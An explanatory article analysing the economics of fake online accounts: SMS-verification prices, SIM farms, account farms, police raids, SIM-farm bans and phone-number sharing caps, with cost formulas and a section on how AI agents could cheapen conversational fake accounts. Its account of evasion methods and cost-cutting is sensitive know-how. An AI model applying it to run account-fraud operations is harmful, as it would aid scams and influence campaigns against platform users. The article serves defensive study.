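# How cheap, capable AI agents may change the economics of fake account operations

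## How fake accounts are made, sold and used

A fake account is an account on an online platform whose stated holder does not exist or does not control it. Examples include an invented customer's account on a review site and a real teenager's meme page that a stranger has bought. Some fake accounts do no harm, but *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) singles out stealing personal data, promoting cryptocurrency scams and taking part in political influence operations as malicious uses.

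People want such accounts in bulk because platforms count likes and votes, and each one carries weight on the assumption that a separate person is behind it. When one party poses as many participants in such a system, computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Douceur, who showed that without a central authority, a distributed system cannot in general stop one party from presenting many identities. Social media companies are central authorities, but they mostly do not know who their users are. So they make each new account take some money or effort to create, and a trade has grown up to supply whatever they require.

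### From phone number to registration

The phone number is usually the hardest part to get. Most platforms text a one-time code to a number and ask the applicant to type it in. This check is called SMS verification, and sellers use the same name for their product, a single code received on a customer's behalf. They receive the codes using SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and connect them to mobile networks. A site running many SIM boxes is called a SIM farm. The customer gets only the code, so the seller can use the card again on other platforms. One card can serve hundreds of platforms, the researcher Anton Dek explains in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. When European police shut down one such service in October 2025, they seized 1,200 SIM boxes holding 40,000 active cards. The service had supplied numbers to people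 in more than 80 countries, the security news site CyberScoop reported.

The people who supply one-time codes may be different from those who exploit them. In The Pioneer's *Ahmedabad 'boss scam' probe uncovers 4,500 SIM cards, links to China, Pakistan* (2026), Indian police describe how a SIM card in an unwitting customer's name provided a working number, which was used to get a one-time code and then a WhatsApp account. Police say the suppliers passed about 21,000 codes to cybercriminals.

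An email address is much easier to get. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The sellers had confirmed 77% of the accounts by email, using a different address for each, mostly from the big free webmail providers. Those email accounts were also fake and available in bulk, so weak registration checks at one company lowered costs for people attacking another.

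The next step is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to separate people from software. Solving services complete it for a fee, some with image-recognition programs and some with paid workers. Every application also comes from a network address, which identifies an internet connection, and a platform that sees hundreds of applications from one address can start refusing them. Proxy sellers rent out thousands of addresses by relaying customers' traffic through other machines. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the account sellers they studied owned or rented access to thousands of hijacked computers.

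The platform may also look at the device, meaning the phone or browser and its settings. Vendors sell software that makes each account appear to run on a separate machine. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024), part of a series of platform tests by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, describes this software. A verification bypass service sells a way past a phone, CAPTCHA or identity check. Most of these businesses operate openly, which struck the NATO centre's researchers in an earlier study of the black market.

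Software can automate account registration on some platforms. For the latest round of the tests in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) connected SMS and email services to a program that registered accounts automatically on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the researchers' accounts immediately after creation. The researchers could not automate registration on VKontakte, a Russian network that accepts sign-ups only through its mobile app.

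### Ageing, sale and removal

An account farm is a business that registers accounts in bulk, ages them and sells or rents them. Ageing can mean simply waiting, but many farms also have the new accounts like posts, add friends and join discussions until they resemble ordinary users. According to Thomas and colleagues, buyers value aged accounts because platforms disable a new account on weak signs of misbehaviour but require much stronger evidence against an old one, for fear of locking out real people. The accounts in their study had been held for a median of 31 days before sale, and one seller's for a median of 323. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of those that stayed dormant, so farms could hold unsold accounts with fairly little risk of losing them, at least in 2013.

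According to the University of Cambridge, small vendors broker existing accounts or build them up by hand, while large ones take bulk orders and run customer support. In *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024) counted 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024, many with an existing audience. Vendors sometimes cheat buyers by selling the same account twice. Thomas and colleagues found that 6% of the accounts they bought were resold to a second customer, typically within five days.

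Other customers in effect rent accounts. They order, say, a hundred likes, and the seller delivers them from accounts that it keeps for the next order. In the 2025 tests, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ordered engagement for 126 posts, and 30,011 different accounts delivered it.

Accounts last for widely varying times before the platform removes them. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought 2,217 Google accounts that had passed SMS verification for their 2014 study, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*. Google had removed 68% of them within a month, which implies an average life of about 26 days if the daily risk of removal was constant. In the 2025 tests, five weeks after the purchases, VKontakte had removed 96% of the accounts involved and TikTok had removed 4%.

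### Who buys them

Sellers of likes, views and followers need a supply of accounts. *Towards Automatic Discovery of Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2018), a study of largely Russian criminal markets, found that every supply chain behind paid boosting used large numbers of accounts. Account sellers also bought boosting, proxies and malware to sell more accounts.

Most buyers of likes are businesses. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk followed 6,632 accounts that had filled their own orders for fake engagement and found them promoting personal blogs, cryptocurrency and online shops. Some of these accounts also promoted political content, on around 17 topics on X alone. An influence campaign can therefore hire accounts for each order without owning any. State campaigns are harder to see because they often run their own infrastructure, though Dek suspects they outsource some of the work to smaller vendors.

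Scammers buy accounts with followers because they look trustworthy to strangers and save the months it takes to build an audience. Of the 11,457 advertised accounts that Beluri and colleagues could inspect, about a third (3,769) had posted scam material, most often about cryptocurrency. Because these accounts were up for sale, at least some of the scamming probably predates the sale. Spammers care more about volume than reputation. Thomas and colleagues estimated that the 27 sellers in the Twitter study, during their active months, registered 10–20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam.

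### What an account costs per day

All these buyers face the same arithmetic:

cost per account-day = a/(s × L) + o

Here a is the cost of one registration attempt, s is the share of attempts that succeed, L is the account lifetime (the expected number of days before the platform removes or disables the account) and o is the running cost per day. Getting 1,000 usable accounts takes 1,000/s attempts, so the entry cost of each one, including failed attempts, is a/s. Dividing this by L and adding o gives the formula. For a buyer of finished accounts, a is the purchase price and s is the share of accounts that work on delivery.

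An operation is worth running as long as an account's daily value, v, exceeds this sum. For a seller of likes, v is the account's daily revenue. For a scammer, v is an average across accounts, because most may earn nothing and a few may earn a great deal. A political campaign may have no revenue, in which case v is the most its sponsor will pay per account per day.

In a made-up example, each attempt costs $0.30 and half succeed, so the entry cost is $0.60 per account. Over the account's 30-day life, that is $0.02 a day. Running the account costs another $0.01 a day, for a total of $0.03. If the account brings in $0.05 a day, the operator makes a daily profit of $0.02, or $20 on a thousand accounts.

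Each defence affects one term of the comparison. The last column shows how much that term must change, with the others fixed, to reduce the hypothetical profit to zero.

| Term | Defences that move it | Break-even change |
|---|---|---|
| a, cost of an attempt | Requiring a dearer phone number or an identity check | $0.30 to $0.60 |
| s, share that succeed | Refusing suspect numbers, addresses or devices | 50% to 25% |
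| L, lifetime in days | Finding and removing accounts sooner | 30 to 15 |
| o, daily running cost | Repeating checks on existing accounts | $0.01 to $0.03 |
| v, daily value | Deleting fake likes, showing suspect posts to fewer people | $0.05 to $0.03 |

Because a, s and L combine by multiplication, a platform that doubles a and halves both s and L raises the daily entry cost eightfold, from $0.02 to $0.16. The running cost, o, is added separately, and its share of the total depends on how long accounts last. For a spam account that lasts two days, nearly all of the cost comes from a/s. If an account lasts a year, the entry cost per day is very small and o makes up most of the total.

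In practice, s varies widely. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At equal prices, the worse provider would be over four times as expensive per account. But a low s doesn't stop sellers if attempts are nearly free. In the 2013 study, 92% of sellers' registration attempts failed once Twitter demanded a CAPTCHA, yet they still delivered thousands of accounts.

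The formula simplifies two important things. Platforms may remove accounts in batches after spotting a shared trait, so many of an operation's accounts can be lost at once. The operator also doesn't always pay *a* again for each new account, because several accounts can share one phone number or address. Maleki and colleagues separate these shared costs from identity-specific ones, which the operator must pay for every account. They also point out that cheaper identities do not automatically give an operator more influence, since that depends on how the system distributes influence, which the formula represents as *v*.

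### What an AI agent could change

An AI agent is a language model connected to software so that it can carry out many-step tasks, such as using a website, by itself. A script, by contrast, repeats steps fixed in advance. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built an automated system that wrote posts with a language model, made pictures and videos to go with them, and published the results on all seven platforms they tested, without human help after setup. That system still followed a fixed sequence of steps. An agent could choose which conversation to join, answer the replies and find another way to continue when a page changed.

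AI agents could change o, the cost of operating an account, more than any other term. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk found that fake comments sell for several times as much as likes or views, and attributed the gap to the work involved. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an account able to hold a conversation is worth $0.50 a day and a person running it costs $1.00. The account loses money however cheap its phone number is. If an agent does the same work for $0.10, the account costs $0.12 a day, including the earlier entry cost, and makes a profit of $0.38. An account that only clicks "like" gains nothing from this, because replacing its one-cent script with a ten-cent agent would turn its small profit into a loss.

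An agent helps less at registration. It can replace the labour in a, and it may raise s where clumsy automation caused the failures, but it cannot supply a SIM card or make a platform trust a phone number it distrusts. It could raise or lower L. Varied, responsive behaviour is harder to tell from a real user's, but thousands of accounts running on one model may share patterns of behaviour that a platform can learn to recognise.

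As for v, a convincing conversation is worth more than a canned comment, at least while few sellers can supply one. Once many can, competition should push the price of a fake comment down towards the cost of producing it. That would hurt comment sellers but leave scammers and influence campaigns largely unaffected, because their return comes from the people they deceive.

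## The market for phone verifications

The phone code has the best-documented price of anything used in a registration attempt. Sellers of SMS verification post their prices openly, and since July 2024 Dek and colleagues at the University of Cambridge have published them daily in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI). They built the index because nobody had studied this market systematically. It covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, including social networks, dating apps, online banks and crypto exchanges.

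One seller of phone verifications told Reuters that it operates legally and serves software testers, marketers and people protecting their personal data. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, accepts that such uses exist but says the companies "don't exist for that purpose".

### How the index works

The Cambridge team found 17 vendors and ranked them by web traffic. COTSI's *Methodology* reports that the largest received 16.3 million visits between March and May 2023, about 44% of the total for all 17. The researchers chose vendors from the top ten that published both prices and stock in a form a program could read, preferably without a login, and whose codes seemed as good as other vendors'. Four vendors feed the index at a time according to the University of Cambridge, or five according to the methodology page. Others are kept in reserve.

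For every combination of country and platform, a script records the price of one code and the number of codes available each day. The site then averages the prices, weighted by stock. If one vendor offers 9,000 codes at $0.05 and another offers 1,000 at $0.50, the average is 9.5 cents. The index measures what vendors offer, which may differ from what people buy, so a large stock of cheap codes that nobody wants will pull the average down. The choice of vendors may also lower it, since the researchers left out the second-largest, which charged more and required a login.

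The stock figures are counts of verification codes, and one SIM card can supply hundreds of codes. In December 2025 the vendors in the index listed over 1.7 million verifications for Malaysia. If each card served all 546 platforms that COTSI covered at its launch, about 3,100 cards could supply them all. The researchers also suspected several vendors of reselling codes from others, so the same card could be counted in two vendors' stock.

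### What a code costs

These are average prices for the year to July 2025:

| Country of the number | Price, all platforms | Platform | Price, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Facebook (listed as Meta) | $0.08 |

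A Japanese number cost about sixty times as much as a Russian one. Prices can vary even more by platform. The Malaysian news site Malaysiakini checked local prices on 23 December 2025 for its article *'Verifying' fake accounts via SMS cheaper than your coffee* (2025). A code for Discord cost one cent, one for Facebook 18 cents and one for WhatsApp $1.42. The average for a Malaysian number was 40 cents. In the same month, Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* reported that a US number cost about $3 for use on WhatsApp and 8 cents for use on X.

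An average for a country or a platform can therefore be a poor guide to the cost of a particular operation. An operation that needs American WhatsApp accounts pays over ten times the US average, while one that needs X accounts registered in any country pays a few cents each.

### Why prices differ

Vendors need SIM cards, so prices depend on how expensive and difficult the cards are to get. In Japan, cards are expensive and buyers must prove that they live in the country. Australia also has expensive cards and photo-ID rules. It is hard to separate the effect of card prices from that of the rules in these two countries, but Türkiye's case suggests that rules alone can raise prices. Cards are cheap there, yet codes are still relatively expensive, and the researchers point to a complicated registration process that links each number to a passport.

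Requiring identification does not guarantee a high price, because what matters to a vendor is how hard it is to get cards by the thousand. Malaysia requires identification for every SIM card, and its codes still averaged 40 cents. One reason may be that a person can hold many cards. In October 2025 a deputy minister said that new rules would limit citizens to two prepaid cards per operator, but Malaysiakini pointed out that, with 12 licensed operators, each citizen could still have 24. Sellers can also register cards to people without their knowledge, as in the Ahmedabad case.

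Vendors then spread the cost of each card over many sales, generally one per platform. Dek says that vendors recover the cost of the card from codes in high demand, such as those for Facebook and Telegram, and make their profit on the rest. If a card costs $3 and the vendor sells one WhatsApp code for $1.00, one Telegram code for $0.90 and 30 other codes at 10 cents each, the vendor takes in $4.90. The first two codes and 11 of the others cover the cost of the card, and each sale after that is almost all profit, so vendors can sell a Discord code for a cent.

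This also weakens any policy that works by raising the price of SIM cards. If the card in the example went up by $1, the vendor could recover the increase by adding about 3 cents to the price of each of the 32 codes. Adding a dollar to the cost of every account would require a much larger increase or a limit on how many platforms a card can serve.

#### Virtual and physical numbers

Some vendors avoid SIM cards by renting virtual numbers from companies that provide messaging services to businesses. These numbers are cheap and easy to buy by the thousand, but their records often show which kind of company they came from, and many platforms now refuse them. A number from an ordinary mobile operator is much harder to tell from a real customer's, whether it is on a physical SIM card or an eSIM, which is built into the phone and activated by software.

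This kind of filtering raised the price of Google phone-verified accounts (accounts that have passed SMS verification). A 2014 study by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues tracked the market for these accounts for ten months. Some sellers had found that free internet-telephone numbers passed the check, and others used short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia. Over the same period, the market price of an account fell by 30–40%. The fall lasted until Google began penalising verifications from the phone companies that sellers abused most. This required nothing new from honest users, although anyone with a number from one of those companies presumably found it harder to register.

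Some virtual numbers are free and shared. Public websites display the texts they receive, so anyone can use them. For *Your Code is 0000* (2023), Moreno, Matic and colleagues monitored 17,141 such numbers on 29 sites for almost a year in 2021–22 and collected 70.95 million messages. Nearly 80% contained a one-time code, a single-use link or both, compared with 67.6% in a study from 2018. The messages came from more than 200 well-known services, including banks.

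The free numbers received about 4,100 messages each on average, which helps to explain why people pay for private ones. Someone has probably already used a given free number on any popular platform, and anyone can read the login codes sent to it. The sites are also short-lived. When the researchers repeated their search 18 months later, about half of the original 29 no longer appeared. Free numbers are therefore better suited to someone who wants a single throwaway account than to an account farm, which has to keep control of the accounts it sells.

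#### Whether other users can see the country

WhatsApp and Telegram codes cost around ten times as much as codes for X or Facebook. The Cambridge team attributes this to WhatsApp and Telegram tying each account to a phone number that other people can see. A message to a German voter from an Indonesian number looks odd, so the operator has to buy a German number at the German price. Facebook users usually cannot tell where an account was registered, so an operator can buy whichever number is cheapest.

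Roozenbeek gave Reuters a second possible reason, that messaging apps may vet new accounts more strictly, and described X as "quite lax compared to others". WhatsApp says it screens users with technical and behavioural signals as well as the phone number. If more registrations fail, vendors need better numbers and can charge more for them. Both explanations fit the averages, but they suggest different remedies. If visibility is the reason, other platforms could raise attackers' costs by showing where each account was registered, as X has recently begun to do. The researchers recommend such labels but add that many vendors already sell ways around them.

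### What a working code costs

The index gives the price of a code, but not every code produces an account. The Cambridge researchers tested two providers, which had success rates of 21% and over 90%, and attributed much of the difference to the use of virtual versus physical SIMs.

The cost of each successful attempt depends on who pays for the failures. A vendor can easily refund the buyer when the platform will not text the number, but has less reason to do so when the code arrives and the platform then blocks the new account. A refund also doesn't cover the buyer's other costs. For example, Dek notes that some platforms ban the network address after a failed registration, so the buyer may have to replace it.

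The table below uses the US average of $0.26 as the price of a code and an invented $0.02 for the other costs of each attempt.

| Who pays for failed codes | 21% succeed | 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | $1.33 | $0.31 |
| The vendor, through refunds | $0.36 | $0.28 |

If the buyer pays for failed codes, the reliable provider could charge more than a dollar per code before losing its advantage. With full refunds, the gap in cost per account shrinks to 8 cents, though it would grow again if each failure cost the buyer more than 2 cents. So a platform that detects bad numbers does more damage if it also makes failed attempts expensive, for example by refusing further applications from the same address.

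### Prices before elections

If influence campaigns buy accounts, demand should rise before elections. The Cambridge team tested this by tracking prices for eight platforms during the 30 days before 61 national elections, held between the summers of 2024 and 2025. In the country holding the election, the price of Telegram codes rose by an average of 12% and that of WhatsApp codes by 15%. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for the other six platforms, including Facebook and Instagram.

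The pattern fits the argument about visible phone numbers. A campaign aimed at one country's WhatsApp users needs local numbers and pushes up their price, while a campaign on Facebook can spread its purchases worldwide. So the lack of a price rise on Facebook is weak evidence that campaigns were not buying accounts there. They could have bought foreign numbers, or accounts that a farm had registered months earlier. State campaigns with their own infrastructure would not appear in the data.

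A price rise before an election also doesn't prove that campaigns were buying. WhatsApp and Telegram may screen registrations more strictly at that time, which would make working numbers scarcer and more expensive even if demand stayed the same. Vendors may raise prices because they expect campaigns to buy. Scammers may also be more active, and need more numbers, when people are getting a lot of unfamiliar political messages. Stock figures could help distinguish these explanations, since a burst of buying should reduce the stock of local numbers, but vendors can restock.

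Even if demand caused the whole price rise, the price alone isn't enough to work out how much sales grew, because that also depends on how easily vendors can find more phone numbers. If vendors supply only 2% more codes when the price rises 10%, a 15% price rise corresponds to about 3% more sales, but if they supply 40% more, it corresponds to about 60% more.

The price increases are also small in dollar terms. At average prices, verification codes for 10,000 WhatsApp accounts cost $10,200, and a 15% increase adds $1,530. A national campaign could easily afford that, so the increase is more useful to researchers as a signal than to platforms as a deterrent.

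### Inside a SIM box business

The October 2025 raids in Latvia, which police called Operation SIMCARTEL, give a rare view of a supplier. Seven people were under arrest by the end of the operation, and officers had searched 26 places. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025), from the EU agency that coordinated the prosecutors, describes a group that ran frauds and also sold its tools to other criminals. Its customers could rent numbers from more than 80 countries. (The "more than 80 countries" in CyberScoop's report were those of the customers, but Eurojust's version fits better with what police found out about the supply of cards.)

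The service looked like an ordinary company to its customers. The Record's *European police bust network selling thousands of phone numbers to scammers* (2025) describes a polished website and a logistics operation that bought SIM cards in dozens of countries. Some customers used the numbers for more than receiving a single verification code. Eurojust lists fake online shops that gave rented numbers as their contact details, and callers who posed as police officers to Russian-speaking victims.

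Investigators traced more than 49 million accounts to the service, or 1,225 for each of the 40,000 active cards in its SIM boxes. That is too many for one card to have produced. Infosecurity Magazine's *Criminal SIM Card Supply Network Busted by Europol* reports that police also seized hundreds of thousands of cards outside the boxes. Some may have been new, but others had probably been used already, and the group may have thrown away more used cards. If the group had used 200,000 cards in addition to the active ones, the average would be about 200 accounts per card.

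If each card could open one account on each of 546 platforms, 49 million accounts would require at least about 90,000 cards, more than twice as many as the boxes held. The minimum would be lower if some platforms accepted the same phone number more than once, and much higher if customers wanted codes for only a few dozen popular platforms.

Selling 49 million codes would have brought in $4.9 million at 10 cents each, or $24.5 million at 50 cents, which COTSI gives as the typical price. If the group used 240,000 cards, even the lower figure comes to about $20 per card, so the business could have made money on cards costing several dollars each. Police froze about $833,000 in bank and cryptocurrency accounts.

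Investigators also linked the network to more than 3,200 fraud cases, with losses of about $5.8 million in Austria and Latvia, according to CyberScoop's *Europol dismantles cybercrime network linked to $5.8M in financial losses*. That is one known case for every 15,000 accounts and about 12 cents of known loss per account. The real losses must be higher, because those totals leave out other countries and victims who never went to the police. Even counting only known losses, a fraud could be profitable when nearly every account earns nothing. At 10 cents a code, 15,000 accounts cost $1,500, and the average known case brought in about $1,800.

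### Whether raids and closures move prices

SIMCARTEL was one of several recent blows to the market. In September 2025, the US Secret Service dismantled a network around New York with more than 300 servers and 100,000 SIM cards. In November 2026, British police announced eight arrests in a case that began when the mobile operator VodafoneThree spotted suspected SIM farms on its network. Those farms were apparently sending scam texts, and police recovered more than a million stolen payment card details. The same equipment can also receive verification codes. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) quotes a National Crime Agency official as saying that SIM farms let criminals create "huge numbers of fake online accounts".

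The price data in the *Science* paper end on 27 July 2025, before the New York and Latvian raids, so they cannot show whether either raid raised the price of codes. Codes were still for sale two months after the Latvian raid, when vendors offered US numbers for X at 8 cents. A proper test would take the weeks before and after each raid and compare price changes for numbers from the countries whose SIM cards the police seized with those for numbers from similar countries.

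A vendor's closure could make that comparison harder. SMS-Activate, one of the four vendors whose prices the Cambridge study used, went offline on 22 December 2025 without warning or refunds, according to *The SMS-Activate Shutdown*. If the index replaced it with a vendor from its reserve list, the average could jump simply because the new vendor charged different prices. A rival seller with customers to gain wrote the post, so its account of the closure, including the figure of more than 200,000 users a month, needs some caution. The closure came 11 days after the *Science* paper appeared. The researchers had warned that publication might lead vendors to hide their data, but the post does not link the two events.

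### Bans on SIM farms and registration for others

Raids remove one supplier at a time. Russia and the UK have gone further and outlawed parts of the trade itself.

Russia banned the registration of accounts on behalf of third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended codes for Russian numbers, the University of Cambridge reports. Vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. The law seems to have stopped vendors from selling Russian codes, but it would have made little difference to a buyer who could use any number. Russian codes had averaged 8 cents and British ones 10 cents, so switching to a British number cost about 2 cents more per account. Buyers who needed a Russian number for WhatsApp or Telegram could not switch.

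The UK has banned SIM farms. Jackson (2026), in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*, describes these as devices that can use five or more SIM cards, at the same time or in turn. The Home Office proposed two offences, possessing a SIM farm and supplying one, with exceptions for people who have a good reason or have made proper checks on their customers. The penalty is an unlimited fine in England and Wales and a fine of up to £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

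The government announced the ban on SIM farms in April 2025, which the Cambridge researchers give as the date of the law. According to the Home Office page *Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, the bill became law on 29 April 2026. The government had said the ban would start six months later, which would be 29 October. In July the Home Office published guidance for police and the public, *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026). On 3 November the fraud minister, Lord Hanson, said the ban was in force.

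It is too early to measure the effect, and the government may struggle to do so later. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's impact assessments, rated the plans for monitoring and evaluating this and three other measures "very weak" in its *Crime and policing bill opinion* (2025). It asked for specific indicators of success and a clear timetable. COTSI could supply one such indicator, the price of a British number compared with prices in countries that have no ban.

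The change may be small. In a Lords debate in January 2026, a peer holding an iPad with a built-in SIM objected that the draft covered only devices that take physical cards (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Virtual numbers also don't require a SIM box in Britain. The Latvian group ran cards from dozens of countries, so a vendor could presumably buy British cards and operate them abroad, where a British ban on possessing the boxes would not apply.

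Other British rules target scam texts sent from the same cards. In July 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom, told mobile networks to limit how many texts a pay-as-you-go SIM can send, according to Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators*. The limit makes mass scam texting harder but barely affects account verification, because cards used for that mainly receive texts.

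## Many accounts on one phone number, and limits on sharing

A phone code normally produces one account. An operation with its own SIM cards can spread the price of a card over several accounts if the platform lets one number verify them all. Maleki and colleagues call this saving identity amortization. In their October 2026 paper, they work out when the saving exists, how large it can get and how low a platform must set its sharing cap to remove it. A sharing cap is a limit on how many accounts one phone number, device or address may support.

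### The cost of g accounts

Suppose that a phone number costs K and can support up to m accounts. Each account also needs a few things of its own, such as an email address and a solved CAPTCHA, which together cost c. If an operation gets a separate number for every account, g accounts cost:

independent cost = g(K + c)

If the accounts share numbers, the operation needs only g/m of them, rounded up to a whole number. With ⌈ ⌉ standing for rounding up:

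shared cost = K⌈g/m⌉ + gc

If one phone number can support five accounts, for example, 12 accounts need three numbers instead of 12. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives a saving of K(g − ⌈g/m⌉), the price of the numbers the operation didn't have to buy. The saving in dollars doesn't depend on c, but it is a smaller share of the total bill when c is higher.

A platform that budgets for one number per account will overestimate what an attack costs. Because ⌈g/m⌉ is never smaller than g/m, the shared cost is at least g(K/m + c). Dividing the independent cost by this minimum cancels g and leaves:

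largest overestimate = (K + c)/(K/m + c)

An operation that fills every phone number reaches this figure exactly, and any large operation comes close. The figure cannot exceed m, so if each number supports five accounts, the platform's estimate is too high by at most a factor of five, and it reaches that factor only when c is zero.

The next account can cost much less than the average one. With five accounts per number, the sixth account costs K + c because it needs a new number, but the seventh to tenth cost only c each. An operation can therefore grow very cheaply until its existing numbers are full.

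### When sharing starts to pay

Attackers can usually either buy a code from a vendor, which works for one account, or buy a SIM card, which may cost more but support several. Sharing a number saves money only if a fully used card costs less per account than the cheapest way to get a single account.

Suppose a card costs three times as much as a code. Codes are cheaper for one or two accounts, the two cost the same for three, and the card is cheaper for four or more. Four is then what Maleki and colleagues call the onset, the smallest number of accounts at which the card is cheaper. The onset is the first whole number above the ratio of the card's price to the price of the cheapest single verification.

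A platform can also use the onset to set its cap, since a cap one below the onset always removes the saving from sharing. If sharing saves money only at four or more accounts per number, a cap of three removes the whole saving, and a person who wants one account pays the same as before.

### A worked example with phone numbers

Maleki and colleagues applied the model to prices from the 2014 study of Google phone-verified accounts. Verification codes sold for 14 cents each, and bulk SIM cards for 14 to 42 cents. An email address and a solved CAPTCHA together cost 0.57 cents. They set m, the limit on accounts per phone number, to five because 58% of the abusive accounts in that study were registered on numbers with five or more accounts. Google's actual limit may have been higher.

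| | SIM card at $0.14 | SIM card at $0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per account, one code each | $0.1457 | $0.1457 |
| Cost per account, five per card | $0.0337 | $0.0897 |
| Overestimate | 4.32 times | 1.62 times |
| Sharing pays from | 2 accounts | 4 accounts |
| Safe cap | 1 account | 3 accounts |

Sixty accounts would cost $8.74 if each had its own code. Sharing phone numbers among accounts lowers that to $2.02 with the cheaper cards or $5.38 with the more expensive ones.

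The phone number makes up most of the cost in every case, so making the other parts cheaper changes little. If email addresses and CAPTCHA solutions became free, the overestimate would rise from 4.32 to 5 with the cheaper cards and from 1.62 to 1.67 with the more expensive ones. An AI agent that supplied the email addresses and solved the CAPTCHAs for free would save an operation about half a cent per account.

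Market prices at the time fit the model. The cheapest sellers charged 8.5 cents for a finished account, but an account with its own code would have cost them 14.57 cents, so they must have been sharing numbers or using something cheaper than a code.

#### With current code prices

Maleki and colleagues then repeated the calculation with average US and UK code prices from the Cambridge index.

| Code price | SIM card price | Sharing pays from | Safe cap | Overestimate |
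|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, $0.26 | $0.14 | 2 accounts | 1 | 4.32 times |
| US, $0.26 | $0.42 | 2 accounts | 1 | 2.96 times |
| UK, $0.10 | $0.14 | 2 accounts | 1 | 3.14 times |
| UK, $0.10 | $0.42 | 5 accounts | 4 | 1.18 times |

The first row gives the same overestimate as before because a 14-cent card is cheaper than a 26-cent code, so even someone who wanted a single account would buy the card.

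Only the code prices in this table are current. The card prices, the figure of five accounts per card and the other costs are more than a decade old, and Maleki and colleagues warn that the inputs are not a matched set. The card prices probably affect the result most. If a card cost $3, sharing would be cheaper than buying codes only with at least 12 accounts per number at the US code price, or 31 at the UK price. Few platforms are likely to allow that many, so an operation attacking a single platform would do better to buy codes.

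### Comparing the defences

The table below uses the model to compare ways of raising an attacker's costs. It uses the 2014 prices, with SIM cards at 42 cents, and assumes the attacker wants 60 accounts and switches to the cheapest method after each change.

| Change | Added cost of 60 fake accounts | Added cost of one honest account | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.62 times |
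| Email and CAPTCHA cost 1 cent more | $0.60 | $0.01 | 1.56 times |
| Codes cost 1 cent more | $0 | $0.01 | 1.74 times |
| SIM cards cost 1 cent more | $0.12 | $0 | 1.59 times |
| Cap of four accounts per number | $1.26 | $0 | 1.32 times |
| Cap of three accounts per number | $3.36 | $0 | none |

Raising the price of verification codes doesn't affect an attacker who uses SIM cards, so only the honest user pays more. This assumes that the honest user buys a code, but most people already have a phone number and would pay nothing extra. The higher price would fall on people who buy codes for a legitimate reason, such as privacy, and on smaller attackers without their own SIM cards.

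The cap of three does best in the table, but it cannot raise the attacker's cost per account above the price of a code. Once sharing no longer saves money, the attacker buys 60 codes for $8.74 in total, and lowering the cap to two or one does not change that total. To increase the attacker's cost further, a platform has to raise a cost that every account bears. Raising c to 19.6 cents, for instance, would leave an overestimate of 1.2. The attacker would then pay 28 cents per account, almost twice as much as under the cap, but an honest user's cost would rise from about 15 cents to 34 cents.

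#### A cap that was loosened

Tor, a volunteer network that hides its users' locations, limits how many of its servers, called relays, can run on one internet address. In 2023 it raised the limit from two to four and then to eight because addresses were scarce. Maleki and colleagues calculated how this changed the number of addresses an attacker would need in order to control a quarter of the relays that act as directories for hidden websites. With 2,814 honest directory relays, the attacker must add 938, which take up 469 addresses under a limit of two but only 118 under a limit of eight.

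The higher limit cuts the attacker's total bill by 25% if an address costs the same as running a relay, and by 68% if an address costs 20 times as much. The shortage of addresses made the old limit hard on honest volunteers, but it also made the new limit more useful to an attacker.

By August 2023 the number of directory relays had grown to about 4,340, so an attacker would have needed more relays to make up a quarter of them. If an address cost the same as a relay, this growth more than cancelled the attacker's saving. If an address cost five times as much as a relay, the attack was still 28% cheaper than in February. The higher limit may have attracted some of the new relays, but Maleki and colleagues do not claim that it did.

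### Google's restrictions as a test

The best historical evidence on phone caps comes from *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, a 2014 study by Thomas and colleagues. They identified 14 sellers of phone-verified Google accounts and bought from seven of them. The study covers 4,695 purchased accounts and a random sample of 300,000 others. Google had disabled all 300,000 for abuse, according to one researcher's page about the study.

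Phone-verified accounts sold for $85 to $500 per thousand, 10 to 100 times the price of accounts without a phone check. Prices fell 30–40% while some sellers were using free internet-telephone numbers, and two layers of sharing multiplied the number of accounts they could create with each number. At its peak, this method, which no longer works, produced 25 accounts for every CAPTCHA solved. Between October and January, accounts created this way made up 60–80% of the phone-verified accounts Google disabled.

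In January Google blocked the free numbers and limited all other internet-telephone numbers it knew of to one account each. It did the same for numbers from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies. Prices then returned to their earlier level. The researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, and 12% used numbers from the carrier that sellers had abused most, down from 80%. Sellers had started to reach the registration limit, but some had also found internet-telephone services that the researchers had not seen before.

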